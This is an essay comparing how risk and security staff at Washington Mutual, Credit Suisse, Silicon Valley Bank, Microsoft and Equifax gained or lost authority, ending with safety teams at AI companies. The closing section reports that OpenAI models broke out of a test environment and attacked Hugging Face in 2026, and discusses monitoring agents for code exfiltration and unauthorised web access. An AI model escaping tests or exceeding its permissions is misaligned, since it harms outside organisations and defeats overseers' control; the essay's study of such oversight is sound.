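In *Statement of James G. Vanasek* (2010), Vanasek told a Senate hearing that he had repeatedly tried to cap the share of subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit. He also imposed a moratorium on loans to buyers who would not live in the homes, and tried to limit loans made without checking the borrower's income. He doubted that these efforts had done much, because they lacked solid support from top executives. Mortgage managers encouraged exceptions to the bank's policies, and the staff who arranged loans constantly threatened to move to a competitor if the bank turned their customers down.

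At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied thousands of managers with the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". Vanasek spoke next and told them that the slogan had to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". Many of his colleagues thought saying this was very risky for his career. The same year, he asked the chief executive to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement disowning the industry's worst lending practices, but got no answer. Vanasek knew what was wrong and could speak to anyone he liked, but he did not have the chief executive's backing.

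He retired in December 2005, and Ronald Cathcart took over. Cathcart did much of what the supervisors later praised. He says in *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010) that he found an isolated department and put risk managers into each of the bank's four business units. He also set up a risk committee with the heads of all the businesses and arranged regular reports to the board.

Cathcart's department set limits, but the business units had to apply them. The department had no control over how Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender, chose its customers or approved loans. In an interview published by Duke University (2022), Cathcart said that the risk officer for home loans reported both to him and to the head of the home-loans business. An officer in that position who thinks loans are bad has to say so to a boss who is paid to make them. Cathcart thought regulators would probably object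 to this arrangement today.

He had some influence at first. New subprime lending fell significantly in 2006, which he attributed partly to the tighter limits. As losses grew in late 2007, he was left out of meetings about the bank's response. He stopped getting board papers in advance, and senior managers took him off the agenda for board meetings. He feared that neither the board nor the regulator was seeing current estimates of the losses, and he took his concerns to both. In February 2008 he told a director that he could no longer do his job. The chairman dismissed him within weeks.

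The chairman, Kerry Killinger, was also the chief executive. Jamaica Observer's *Ex-WaMu CEO defends bank’s actions before failure* (2010) reports that he fired Cathcart. A reporting line to the board gives a CRO limited protection if his complaint is about the chairman. The regulator did not help much either. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) describes an agency with a culture of deference to the banks it regulated.

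Vanasek and Cathcart both had good reason to tell the Senate that they had tried to stop the bank. Killinger told the same hearing that the bank should have had the chance to work its way through the crisis. Even so, Cathcart's account makes it fairly clear that he had information and, for about two years, access, but that his title gave him little influence once the senior managers who controlled his access turned against him.

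### Credit Suisse and Archegos

At Credit Suisse, the risk limits gave a warning, but nobody enforced them. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, collapsed. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for the bank's board and published its report that July.

Archegos used swaps to bet on the shares of a small number of companies. Credit Suisse bought the shares and passed on the gains, while Archegos had to cover any losses. Archegos paid a deposit, called margin, as security. For many of its swaps, this was only 7.5% of the value of the shares. On a $100 million position that is $7.5 million, so if the shares fell by 30% and Archegos could not pay, the bank would lose $22.5 million. The deposit did not increase when the shares rose, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position. By March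 2021 the bank had more than $20 billion of these positions with Archegos.

Credit Suisse had a $20 million limit on its potential loss from its client Archegos, by one of the bank's measures, but in 2020 the estimated loss was more than ten times that. Risk staff asked questions, and a committee of senior managers from the business and the risk department discussed Archegos that September, but the bank kept trading with it. In early 2021 the bank asked for a deposit that would rise with the risk, but Archegos kept putting off the conversation. Credit Suisse had a contractual right to demand a larger deposit at a few days' notice and did not use it. Between 11 and 19 March, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on the swaps. Archegos defaulted about a week later.

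The investigators found no fraud. They blamed the business for chasing short-term profit and risk staff for failing to insist. The revenue at stake was small, since Archegos had brought in less than $20 million in 2020.

Credit Suisse's CRO sat on its executive board, so the bank would have scored well on several parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's index. But the breaches did not reach the most senior executives until days before the default. The CRO could not use her rank on a problem she had not heard about, and the analysts who knew about it were dealing with salespeople who outranked them in practice. The staff had information, and the bank's limits and contract gave it stop authority, but the staff lacked access to senior executives and any confidence that those executives would back them if they upset a client.

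An automatic stop, like the one in the expenses service's risk acceptance, would have put less burden on the analysts. The business could not have made new trades with a client that was over its limit until an executive signed an exception.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. The previous one stopped doing the job in April 2022, and her successor started in January 2023. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

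The bank served technology companies, whose deposits had grown greatly during the pandemic. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a shortfall nearly as large as the bank's equity.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure shows that the vacancy explains only part of this. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a CRO. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer.

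Suppose a bank has $200 billion in assets, which lose 4% of their value, or $8 billion, if interest rates rise by one percentage point. Its $180 billion in deposits partly offset this loss, because cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high. If the bank assumes in its model that customers will stay for about two years, the offset is roughly 2%, or $3.6 billion, and the net loss is $4.4 billion. If it assumes three years, the offset is $5.4 billion and the net loss is $2.6 billion. A bank with a $3 billion limit on this loss could therefore meet it by changing the assumption from two years to three, without selling any bonds.

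A confident CRO might have refused to accept the new assumption without evidence that customers would stay that long, but the bank had no CRO for eight months. However, the review also found that the bank had tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The board did not hold them to account for the risks they took. A new CRO who demanded that the bank sell bonds at a loss would have been asking her colleagues to accept smaller bonuses.

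So the bank had information about its interest-rate risk, though it then changed the model that supplied it. Before April 2022, the board did not back the limits it had set. After April, the bank also had no one with a CRO's access and authority to raise the matter. The Fed also blamed its own supervisors for not pressing hard enough for changes. They had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks.

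### Rules on standing in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors in Europe and the United States have recently moved in different directions. European Union law already prevented a bank from removing its head of risk without approval from the board members who oversee management. A revised directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. At larger banks, supervisors also assess whether people are suitable for these posts.

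In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has had guidelines since 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They place the head of risk one level below the chief executive and give the board or its risk committee the final decision on hiring, dismissing and paying that person. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only a handful of banks covered. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve had told its examiners, in published principles, to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation.

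The Fed has a point, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite 31 criticisms, and a bank can satisfy many risk-management rules without taking less risk. But a rule about who may dismiss the CRO costs little and requires little paperwork. Under such a rule, Killinger would have had to persuade other directors before he fired Cathcart. The rule would not have helped at HBOS, where risk directors expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank and so had reason to please the people they were checking, even without a threat of dismissal.

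## Authority gained after a crisis, and lost again: information security

Boeing's delegated engineers gained legal protection after two crashes, and large American banks had to appoint chief risk officers after a financial crisis. Information-security staff have also often gained power after crises. Microsoft, for example, gave its security staff much more power in 2002, let much of it lapse, and promised it again in 2024.

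### Why a public failure helps

A serious breach changes what executives believe about their company. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's defences are bad, and that the yearly chance of a breach is 10% if they are bad and 1% if they are good. After a breach, she should raise her estimate that they are bad to 71%. Ten years without another breach should then lower it to 49%, even if nobody has improved anything. If the security team did improve the defences, its success in preventing breaches still weakens its case for funding.

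A breach also changes what line managers want. Once the sales department is losing orders from worried customers, it wants the repairs too. Executives can then move money and people without waiting for the next budget, much as Crozier described.

The authority gained after a crisis doesn't last long, so it helps to have a plan ready. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport policies reached the US government's agenda, found that advocates often had a solution first and waited for a problem to attach it to. After a breach makes the news, the board wants to announce something within weeks. If the security team needs six months to decide what to ask for, a consultant or software vendor will probably have sold the board something else by then.

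### Microsoft before the memo

By 2001 Microsoft had a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that helped product teams make their features safer. Michael Howard, a member, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this approach worked well but could not cover the whole company. Product teams kept asking the same questions, so he and his colleague David LeBlanc answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

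While they were writing it, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) hit Microsoft's products. One, Code Red, used a flaw in Microsoft's web server and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. Some customers began to reconsider using the server.

In October 2001 the security staff of .NET, a new set of tools for building software, showed Howard some flaws they had found. The flaws were serious enough that the .NET team stopped development to train everybody and look for more. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of the book. Gates had read it by the following Monday. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, was already working on a plan for the whole company.

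On 15 January 2002 Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, wrote to all full-time employees. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full, under a sceptical introduction. Gates told employees to fix security problems rather than add features when they could not do both, and recommended Howard and LeBlanc's book. He also announced that the Windows division and others would go through reviews like the one the .NET team had just finished, so much of what he ordered had already been tried on a smaller scale. His main reason was commercial, since he thought customers would not use Microsoft's new products unless they trusted them.

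Howard's account is a company's celebration of itself, written 20 years later, and other accounts differ. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, traces the initiative to senior executive Jim Allchin's reaction to an embarrassing flaw discovered in late 2001. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others, partly because it came from the top of the company. The security staff had prepared practical measures, but they still needed Gates to order them.

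### The halt in Windows development

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on its next server version of Windows, and on updates to two existing versions, so that developers could search the code for security flaws. Microsoft originally planned for 7,000 programmers to stop for February, according to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* that cites the New York Times. Thurrott reports that the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks. Lipner writes in *Practical Assurance* that more than 8,000 people took part, including testers and program managers. If all of them worked on the search full time for ten weeks, it took about 1,600 person-years.

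Because the halt applied to everybody, managers could cooperate without falling behind their colleagues. With an ordinary request for repairs, a manager who spends a month fixing flaws falls behind a colleague who spends it adding features.

But Microsoft could not halt Windows development every year, so the security staff needed a permanent process. They briefed senior leaders and got permission for one about two years after the memo, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

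### The Security Development Lifecycle

The result was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a series of security tasks that product teams have to complete as they build software. By 2005, when Lipner and Howard explained how it worked in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, the SDL was becoming compulsory for any product that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. Some games for young children were exempt.

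Suppose a team is building the invoicing service in which customers could read each other's invoices. At the start, the central security team assigns it a "security buddy", an adviser who stays with the project until release. During design, the team lists what an attacker might want and how the attacker might get it, a step Microsoft calls threat modelling. Reading another customer's invoices should be near the top of the list, along with the remedy, which is to check who owns each invoice. While writing the code, the developers run programs that look for common mistakes, and they test the service with deliberately malformed data. Before release, they review the most exposed code again.

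The central security team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product is finished. It questions the product team and rechecks faults previously judged not to be security problems. For a major product, it also tries to break into it. If the reviewers find several similar flaws, they are supposed to have the product team find out why its earlier work missed them.

Lipner and Howard write that the review gives top management an overall picture of how well the product would withstand attack, and is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". This suggests that management kept the final decision. A drug company's quality unit has more authority, because the company can't legally ship a batch that the unit has rejected. Even so, the first security review significantly changed which features were switched on by default in Windows Server 2003.

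### What the vulnerability counts can show

Microsoft issues a bulletin when it repairs security flaws. It counted 40 critical or important bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and nine for Windows Server 2003 in their first 320 days on sale. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins before the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and 24 after it. The counts probably differ because they cover different periods or degrees of severity, but they show falls of 78% and 61%.

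Lipner and Howard thought the results encouraging but too early for firm claims, and the counts have several weaknesses:

- Microsoft decided what deserved a bulletin and how to rate it. It had no formal ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated those bulletins years later.
- One bulletin can cover several flaws. If a company that used to issue 40 bulletins with one flaw each now issues ten with four each, the count falls by 75% and the number of flaws stays the same.
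- People find more flaws when they look harder. By mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 bulletins for all its products and was on course to beat the previous year's record of 60, although it was taking security more seriously than ever.
- A new product has fewer users than an old one, so attackers may take less interest in it at first.

The counts also don't measure harm to customers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the Windows review had missed. But the fall in the counts is large and appeared in several products. Microsoft's web server, which Code Red had exploited, needed only one bulletin in the two years after its 2003 release, for a component that customers had to install themselves. Microsoft's software probably did become safer, though it is unclear by how much.

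### How the response center lost influence

The Microsoft Security Response Center decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Former employees told ProPublica, for an investigation published in June 2024, that the center's staff had once considered themselves the company's conscience. After Gates's memo, product divisions paid more attention to the center. But its influence faded over the years, and in 2014 Microsoft broke up the separate Trustworthy Computing group that the memo had led to.

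The former employees blamed incentives and a lack of staff. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was trying to catch up with Amazon. Product managers earned bonuses and promotions by releasing new features, and got little for repairing old ones. The center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and had too few people to handle them. One former employee recalled that staff learned to look for reasons to classify a report as "won't fix". Staff often put repairs off until the next version, which could be years away, or ruled that the flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term that at first had no formal definition.

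In 2016, Andrew Harris, a security engineer at Microsoft, began investigating a break-in at a technology company. He found that the intruders might have exploited a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once on their employer's own server and then use cloud programs. The server confirms each employee's identity with a digitally signed token. Harris realised that an intruder who got into the server could steal the signing key and forge a token for anyone in the organisation, leaving almost no trace.

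Harris took the problem to Microsoft's response center, which declined to act because an intruder would first have to break into the server. He then went to the team that managed the product, wanting Microsoft to tell customers to switch off the single login as a temporary measure. Harris says a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but objected that a warning would alert attackers. Switching off the login would also have annoyed the federal government, whose employees logged in with smart cards, while Microsoft was hoping for a huge Pentagon contract. And it would have removed an advantage over Okta, a competitor. Harris was told that it was a business decision, not a technical one.

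Outside researchers published the same technique in 2017, and others demonstrated it in 2019. Harris raised it again with his superiors without success, but he persuaded the New York Police Department, one of his customers, to switch off the single login. He left Microsoft in August 2020. That December, the Russian attack on users of SolarWinds software became public. The hackers had used forged tokens to reach some victims' cloud data. Microsoft then advised customers to do what Harris had proposed three years earlier.

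Much of this account depends on the memory of Harris, who now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. But a former boss, several colleagues and a New York official confirmed parts of it, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. The company said it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry's view. Other researchers also dismissed the danger when they heard about it in 2017, which supports that claim. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that attackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

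The response center had refused Harris before the product team did, so managers overruling security staff only partly explains what happened. The center had too little time for each report, and the executive who oversaw it ran security for the cloud division, which was under pressure to grow. Washington Mutual's risk officer for home loans was in a similar position, since one of his bosses worked in the business he was checking. The SDL also did little to help, because its final review took place before release and customers were already using this product.

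### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge authentication tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, investigated.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a series of mistakes at Microsoft. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft replaced its keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a large outage in its cloud services. It had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, and had no alert to warn that the old key still worked. Another flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open those of companies and governments. The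 State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did, using logs that came only with a more expensive licence.

The decision to stop replacing keys is understandable, since an outage brings complaints the same day. A security team with more influence might have got the managers to finish the automatic system first, or at least set a deadline for it.

The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It quoted Gates's memo and found that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a mistaken public explanation of the theft uncorrected for six months, and advised it to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially. The board compared Microsoft unfavourably with other cloud providers, but much of its information about them came from meetings with those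 providers. The evidence about the key is stronger, since Microsoft cooperated fully and accepted the findings.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after a Russian attack in January 2024 and again after the board's report. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as deflecting criticism at the same hearing.

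Smith promised to change who had power over security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, took overall responsibility, and senior deputy CISOs would oversee the engineering teams. The company was also adding 1,600 security engineers that year and another 800 positions the next. Nadella had told all employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, almost exactly what Gates told employees in 2002.

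Unlike Gates's memo, the new programme linked security to pay. From July 2024, a third of the individual part of each top executive's annual bonus depended on security. An outside party gave the board an independent assessment of progress. Security also became part of every employee's performance review.

This link is weak for the chief executive. GeekWire reports that Nadella's cash bonus for the year to June 2025 was $9.56 million, up from $5.2 million the year before, when he had asked for a reduction. Even if a third of the bonus had depended on security, that third would be about $3.2 million, or 3% of the $96.5 million he received in total, most of it in shares. Ordinary employees' performance reviews may matter more. In Harris's story, product managers' own bosses, not the board, passed them over for fixing flaws or promoted them for adding features.

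One early decision suggests that the initiative had some influence. In June 2024 Microsoft was about to release Recall, a feature that regularly saves pictures of a user's screen. Microsoft first announced that Recall would be off unless the user switched it on, and then delayed the release. Smith cited the first change as an example of the new approach. But outside researchers had already criticized Recall publicly, so the security staff may not deserve all the credit.

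Microsoft has published regular reports on its progress. *Securing our future* (April 2025) claimed the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work, roughly 20 times as much as the 2002 halt. Reviewing an earlier report, Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim to the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products as it did in 2002. Everyone can see when Windows development stops, but the engineering hours could include work that the company would have done anyway.

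Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth, lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Fifteen of the 18 were therefore unfinished more than two and a half years after the initiative began. Microsoft sets the objectives and judges when it has met them. Outsiders lost one way of checking in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

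### Yahoo and Equifax

Yahoo's case shows that a crisis may change little in a company that is short of customers. Chinese hackers had broken into Google and Yahoo by early 2010. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google then comprehensively overhauled its security. Yahoo did much less. In September 2016 the New York Times reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had refused the security team money and put off measures such as better detection of intruders. The report said she had also rejected an automatic reset of all users' passwords after a breach, for fear that the inconvenience would drive them to other email services.

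Yahoo replied that it had been spending more on security. Its security chief, Alex Stamos, had left for Facebook in 2015. The company later admitted that a theft in 2013 had affected all three billion of its accounts, and Verizon paid $350 million less for Yahoo's main business as a result. Google could afford the overhaul because it was growing quickly, so the contrast reflects the two companies' finances as much as their attitudes to security.

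At Equifax, a credit-reporting company, the security department was independent but cut off from the people who ran the computers. In 2017, hackers stole personal data on about 148 million people. In a December 2018 report, the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach entirely preventable and faulted the company's structure. The head of security reported to the chief legal officer, an arrangement that dated from a falling-out between earlier heads of security and IT.

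The security department could tell IT to repair a system but could not make sure it did. In March 2017 the department emailed more than 400 people about a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software and told those responsible to fix it within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the system that customers used to dispute errors in their records. A device that should have spotted the thieves was not inspecting the system's traffic, because a security certificate had expired 19 months earlier. When staff renewed the certificate in July, they noticed the intrusion almost at once.

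Many security professionals want their chief to report to someone outside IT, so that the head of IT can't suppress bad news. Equifax had this arrangement before its breach, and it left the security department as isolated as Saxon's risk function had once been. After the breach, the company hired a new CISO who reported to the chief executive. Security and IT were then both under one person, who had a strong reason to make them work together.

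### Whether breaches bring lasting change

In a 2021 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, Kamiya and colleagues studied cyberattacks on listed American companies, including less famous cases. They found that after a serious attack, boards paid more attention to risk and cut the chief executive's bonus. This is some evidence that breaches lead to change at the top, but a board can pay more attention to risk without giving security staff more power.

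Data on CISOs comes mostly from surveys by firms that do business with them. In 2025 IANS Research, which sells advice to security departments, and Artico Search, which recruits their leaders, reported that security budgets had grown by an average of 4%, half the previous year's rate. In their surveys, most CISOs still report to the head of IT or another technology executive. Both firms gain if companies decide their CISO needs more money or a higher rank. The CISOs who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't.

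These surveys describe many companies at a single point in time, so they can't show how a particular company changes in the years after a breach. A better study would follow companies that were breached and similar ones that were not for a decade, recording how much each company spent on security and who could delay a product, but no such study seems to exist. The belief that security departments gain power after a breach and then lose it is based mainly on cases like Microsoft's.

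### Which powers lasted at Microsoft

Most of the changes that lasted did not depend on people repeatedly choosing them. Microsoft's engineers built protections into the compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, so a developer gets them by setting a few switches. The monthly schedule for security updates, begun in 2003, also survived. So did the SDL, according to Microsoft's own engineers, who adapted it for cloud services and later for AI.

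The instruction to put security before features did not last as well. It depended on thousands of managers choosing security each time, and after a few years their pay and promotions favoured features. The response center kept its job of judging flaws but lost much of its ability to get them repaired. The final review remained a required step, but it suited boxed software with a release date better than cloud services that change every week, and it gave nobody power over a signing key that had been in use since 2016.

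Some parts of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative would also be harder to reverse than others. Microsoft is moving its signing keys into protected hardware and replacing them automatically, and engineers would need a good reason to go back to replacing them by hand. By contrast, the board's compensation committee could remove security from the bonus formula at a single meeting.

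## Which of these methods suit safety teams in AI companies

AI safety teams try to prevent harms such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into another company's computers. At OpenAI, these teams gained power after a public failure in the summer of 2026, much as Microsoft's security staff had in 2002. But a team can't count on a crisis, and some may have to work with very little support.

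### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, imagines a company where ten employees seriously worry about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company is in a great hurry, and although it talks about AI risk in general, it gives little weight to misalignment.

The ten have some freedom, because in many start-ups people who want to do something can do it. But they have little political capital. At best, they can make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris imagines the team having about 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will drop anything that makes other people's work harder.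 Inside their own team, the ten can use methods as complicated as they like.

Suppose a safety team of ten people wants to catch AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) copying the company's code to outside servers. The team could require engineers to ask permission before giving an agent access to the code, but hundreds of them would complain in the first week. Or it could collect the agents' logs each night and have another model search them for suspicious transfers. Nobody outside the team would have to do anything, though the team might discover a theft a day late.

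Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, though he doesn't claim they could make it small. For comparison, he describes a much more careful company that wants less than a 1% chance of its models escaping in their first year of use. He also expects most people worried about the risk to work outside the company, and wants them to prepare research that the ten could use.

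### What the critics said

One reader, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost anything useful affects other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. In a large software system that only just works, any change can break something, so the people who run it want a benefit in return. The same reader accepted that the ten could probably monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact, especially if the monitoring also produced analyses the company wanted. Another reader suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to get round its restrictions.

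Readers also thought 3% of the computing power was too much. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of them. One reader would start from that 1% and reduce it to about 0.3%, because the company would value the ten's work less than its other research. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 3% is $300 million and 0.3% is $30 million. That reader thought 0.3% would still pay for useful work.

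OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never came close to providing the promised amount.

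The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year. If it was using 400 units a year by the end of that period, five would be just over 1%. The public promise also had no yearly schedule, so the company could keep saying the rest would come later. A smaller promise with a monthly amount and a named person to deliver it might have been worth more.

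Another objection is that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little, and Shlegeris's supporters agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. The company might also restrict information so tightly that they could not see the dangerous work, or move its most advanced project into a small trusted group that did not include them. It might even stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they keep causing trouble.

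I find no answer to the last of these in the scenario itself.

 A team can't make itself useful to a project it has never heard of.

Some readers asked whether safety staff should therefore stop resigning in protest. Shlegeris answered that most of the people he had talked to who left did so because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic because he thought enough others there would do the work.

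### Earlier studies of responsible-AI staff

Field studies of an earlier group, staff who worked on fairness, privacy and similar problems in AI products, give the critics some support. In 2021 Rakova and colleagues published a study based on interviews with 26 of these staff. The companies they worked for mostly acted after bad publicity or other outside pressure, and rewarded people for product results that had little to do with preventing harm. Much of the work depended on individuals who had taken it on through their own initiative.

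Ali and colleagues (2023) found much the same among technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over their concerns, and they had trouble expressing those concerns in the numbers their companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they had spent months getting to know. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

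Both studies rely on staff's accounts of their own work and describe companies before the incidents of 2026. A biased hiring tool also poses a different kind of threat to a company than a model that attacks other firms. But the pressure to launch has hardly eased since then.

### Running the pre-release tests

Before a release, a developer tests whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, whether it follows instructions, and whether it reports its own work honestly. A safety team can offer to run all of these tests. A product team could then submit a new version of the model on Monday and get a table of results on Thursday, to use in the release meeting and in the system card, the document many developers publish about a model's abilities and risks.

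Saxon's risk managers gained influence this way because other managers needed their reports and the risk group kept control of the design. AI companies also need such reports, since staff must have something to discuss at the release meeting and customers expect a system card. Keeping control is harder there, because once the pipeline runs automatically, a product team can run it without the safety team, much as Hydro One's engineers learned to manage without the investment-planning department. To keep control, the safety team would have to keep adding tests for new dangers and decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results.

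A safety team should also do some of the dull work by hand. A researcher who reads 50 transcripts a week and answers product engineers' questions will notice things that averages don't show, as Huising's health physicists did while collecting waste. This method suits even the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario, because it reduces their colleagues' work.

### Allies with little time

To win allies, a safety team could assign each researcher to one training or product team for a year or more, while keeping the researcher's desk and boss in the safety department. A similar arrangement worked in the Army clinics. The approach needs time before the first serious disagreement, and a safety department whose members share the researcher's aims.

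Safety teams in AI companies have little time to win trust. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If a researcher needs ten weeks to win a team's trust and the team releases something every six weeks, their first disagreement may well come before they have that trust. However, safety researchers and the people who train models often have the same education and can read each other's code, so they have a smaller gap to close than a psychologist and an infantry commander.

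Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's specialists still have a home department. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different specialists handle different dangers. That puts them closer to the work, but somebody still has to look at the dangers together, which HBOS's group-wide risk committee failed to do.

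### Two emails and an incident log

Written warnings have recently failed at OpenAI. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked other organisations. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and added no new protections.

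In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees' emails seem to have been more specific than Paul Moore's warning at HBOS, and the employees did get an answer. But the tests continued by default, as the DC-10 flights had. OpenAI told a newspaper that it takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

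NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had also complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

A safety team could do better with a shared incident log. Suppose an agent in a coding test tries to open an outside website without permission. The log entry would give the date, what the agent did, what stopped it, who must fix the problem and by when. If ten teams each see this happen once, each may dismiss it as a glitch, but a shared log would show that it happened ten times. If the person responsible misses the deadline, tests of that kind would stop until a named executive signs an extension. Ten worried employees could start the log tomorrow,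 but they would need support from senior management to enforce the rule about missed deadlines.

Staff can also take a warning outside the company. In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for more protection for whistle-blowers, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). The group complained that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. A California law, SB 53, now protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers if they report serious dangers. It also requires these developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share its reports with their directors at least every quarter. Quarterly reporting helps with slow problems, but some release cycles are shorter than a quarter.

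### Who can stop a release

No AI developer's safety team has as much authority to call a halt as a drug company's quality unit does, and executives who are also responsible for the models usually make the final decision.

At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. Jain, who speaks for the safety teams, became interim head of safety systems in July 2026, reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Above them, a board committee can delay a release until the company deals with the committee's safety concerns, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported in 2024. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman, the chief executive, is not a member. When OpenAI restructured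 in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserve the committee's power to halt a release. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press that year whether the committee had ever halted one.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy in force in 2025, this officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. The board had authority over both of them.

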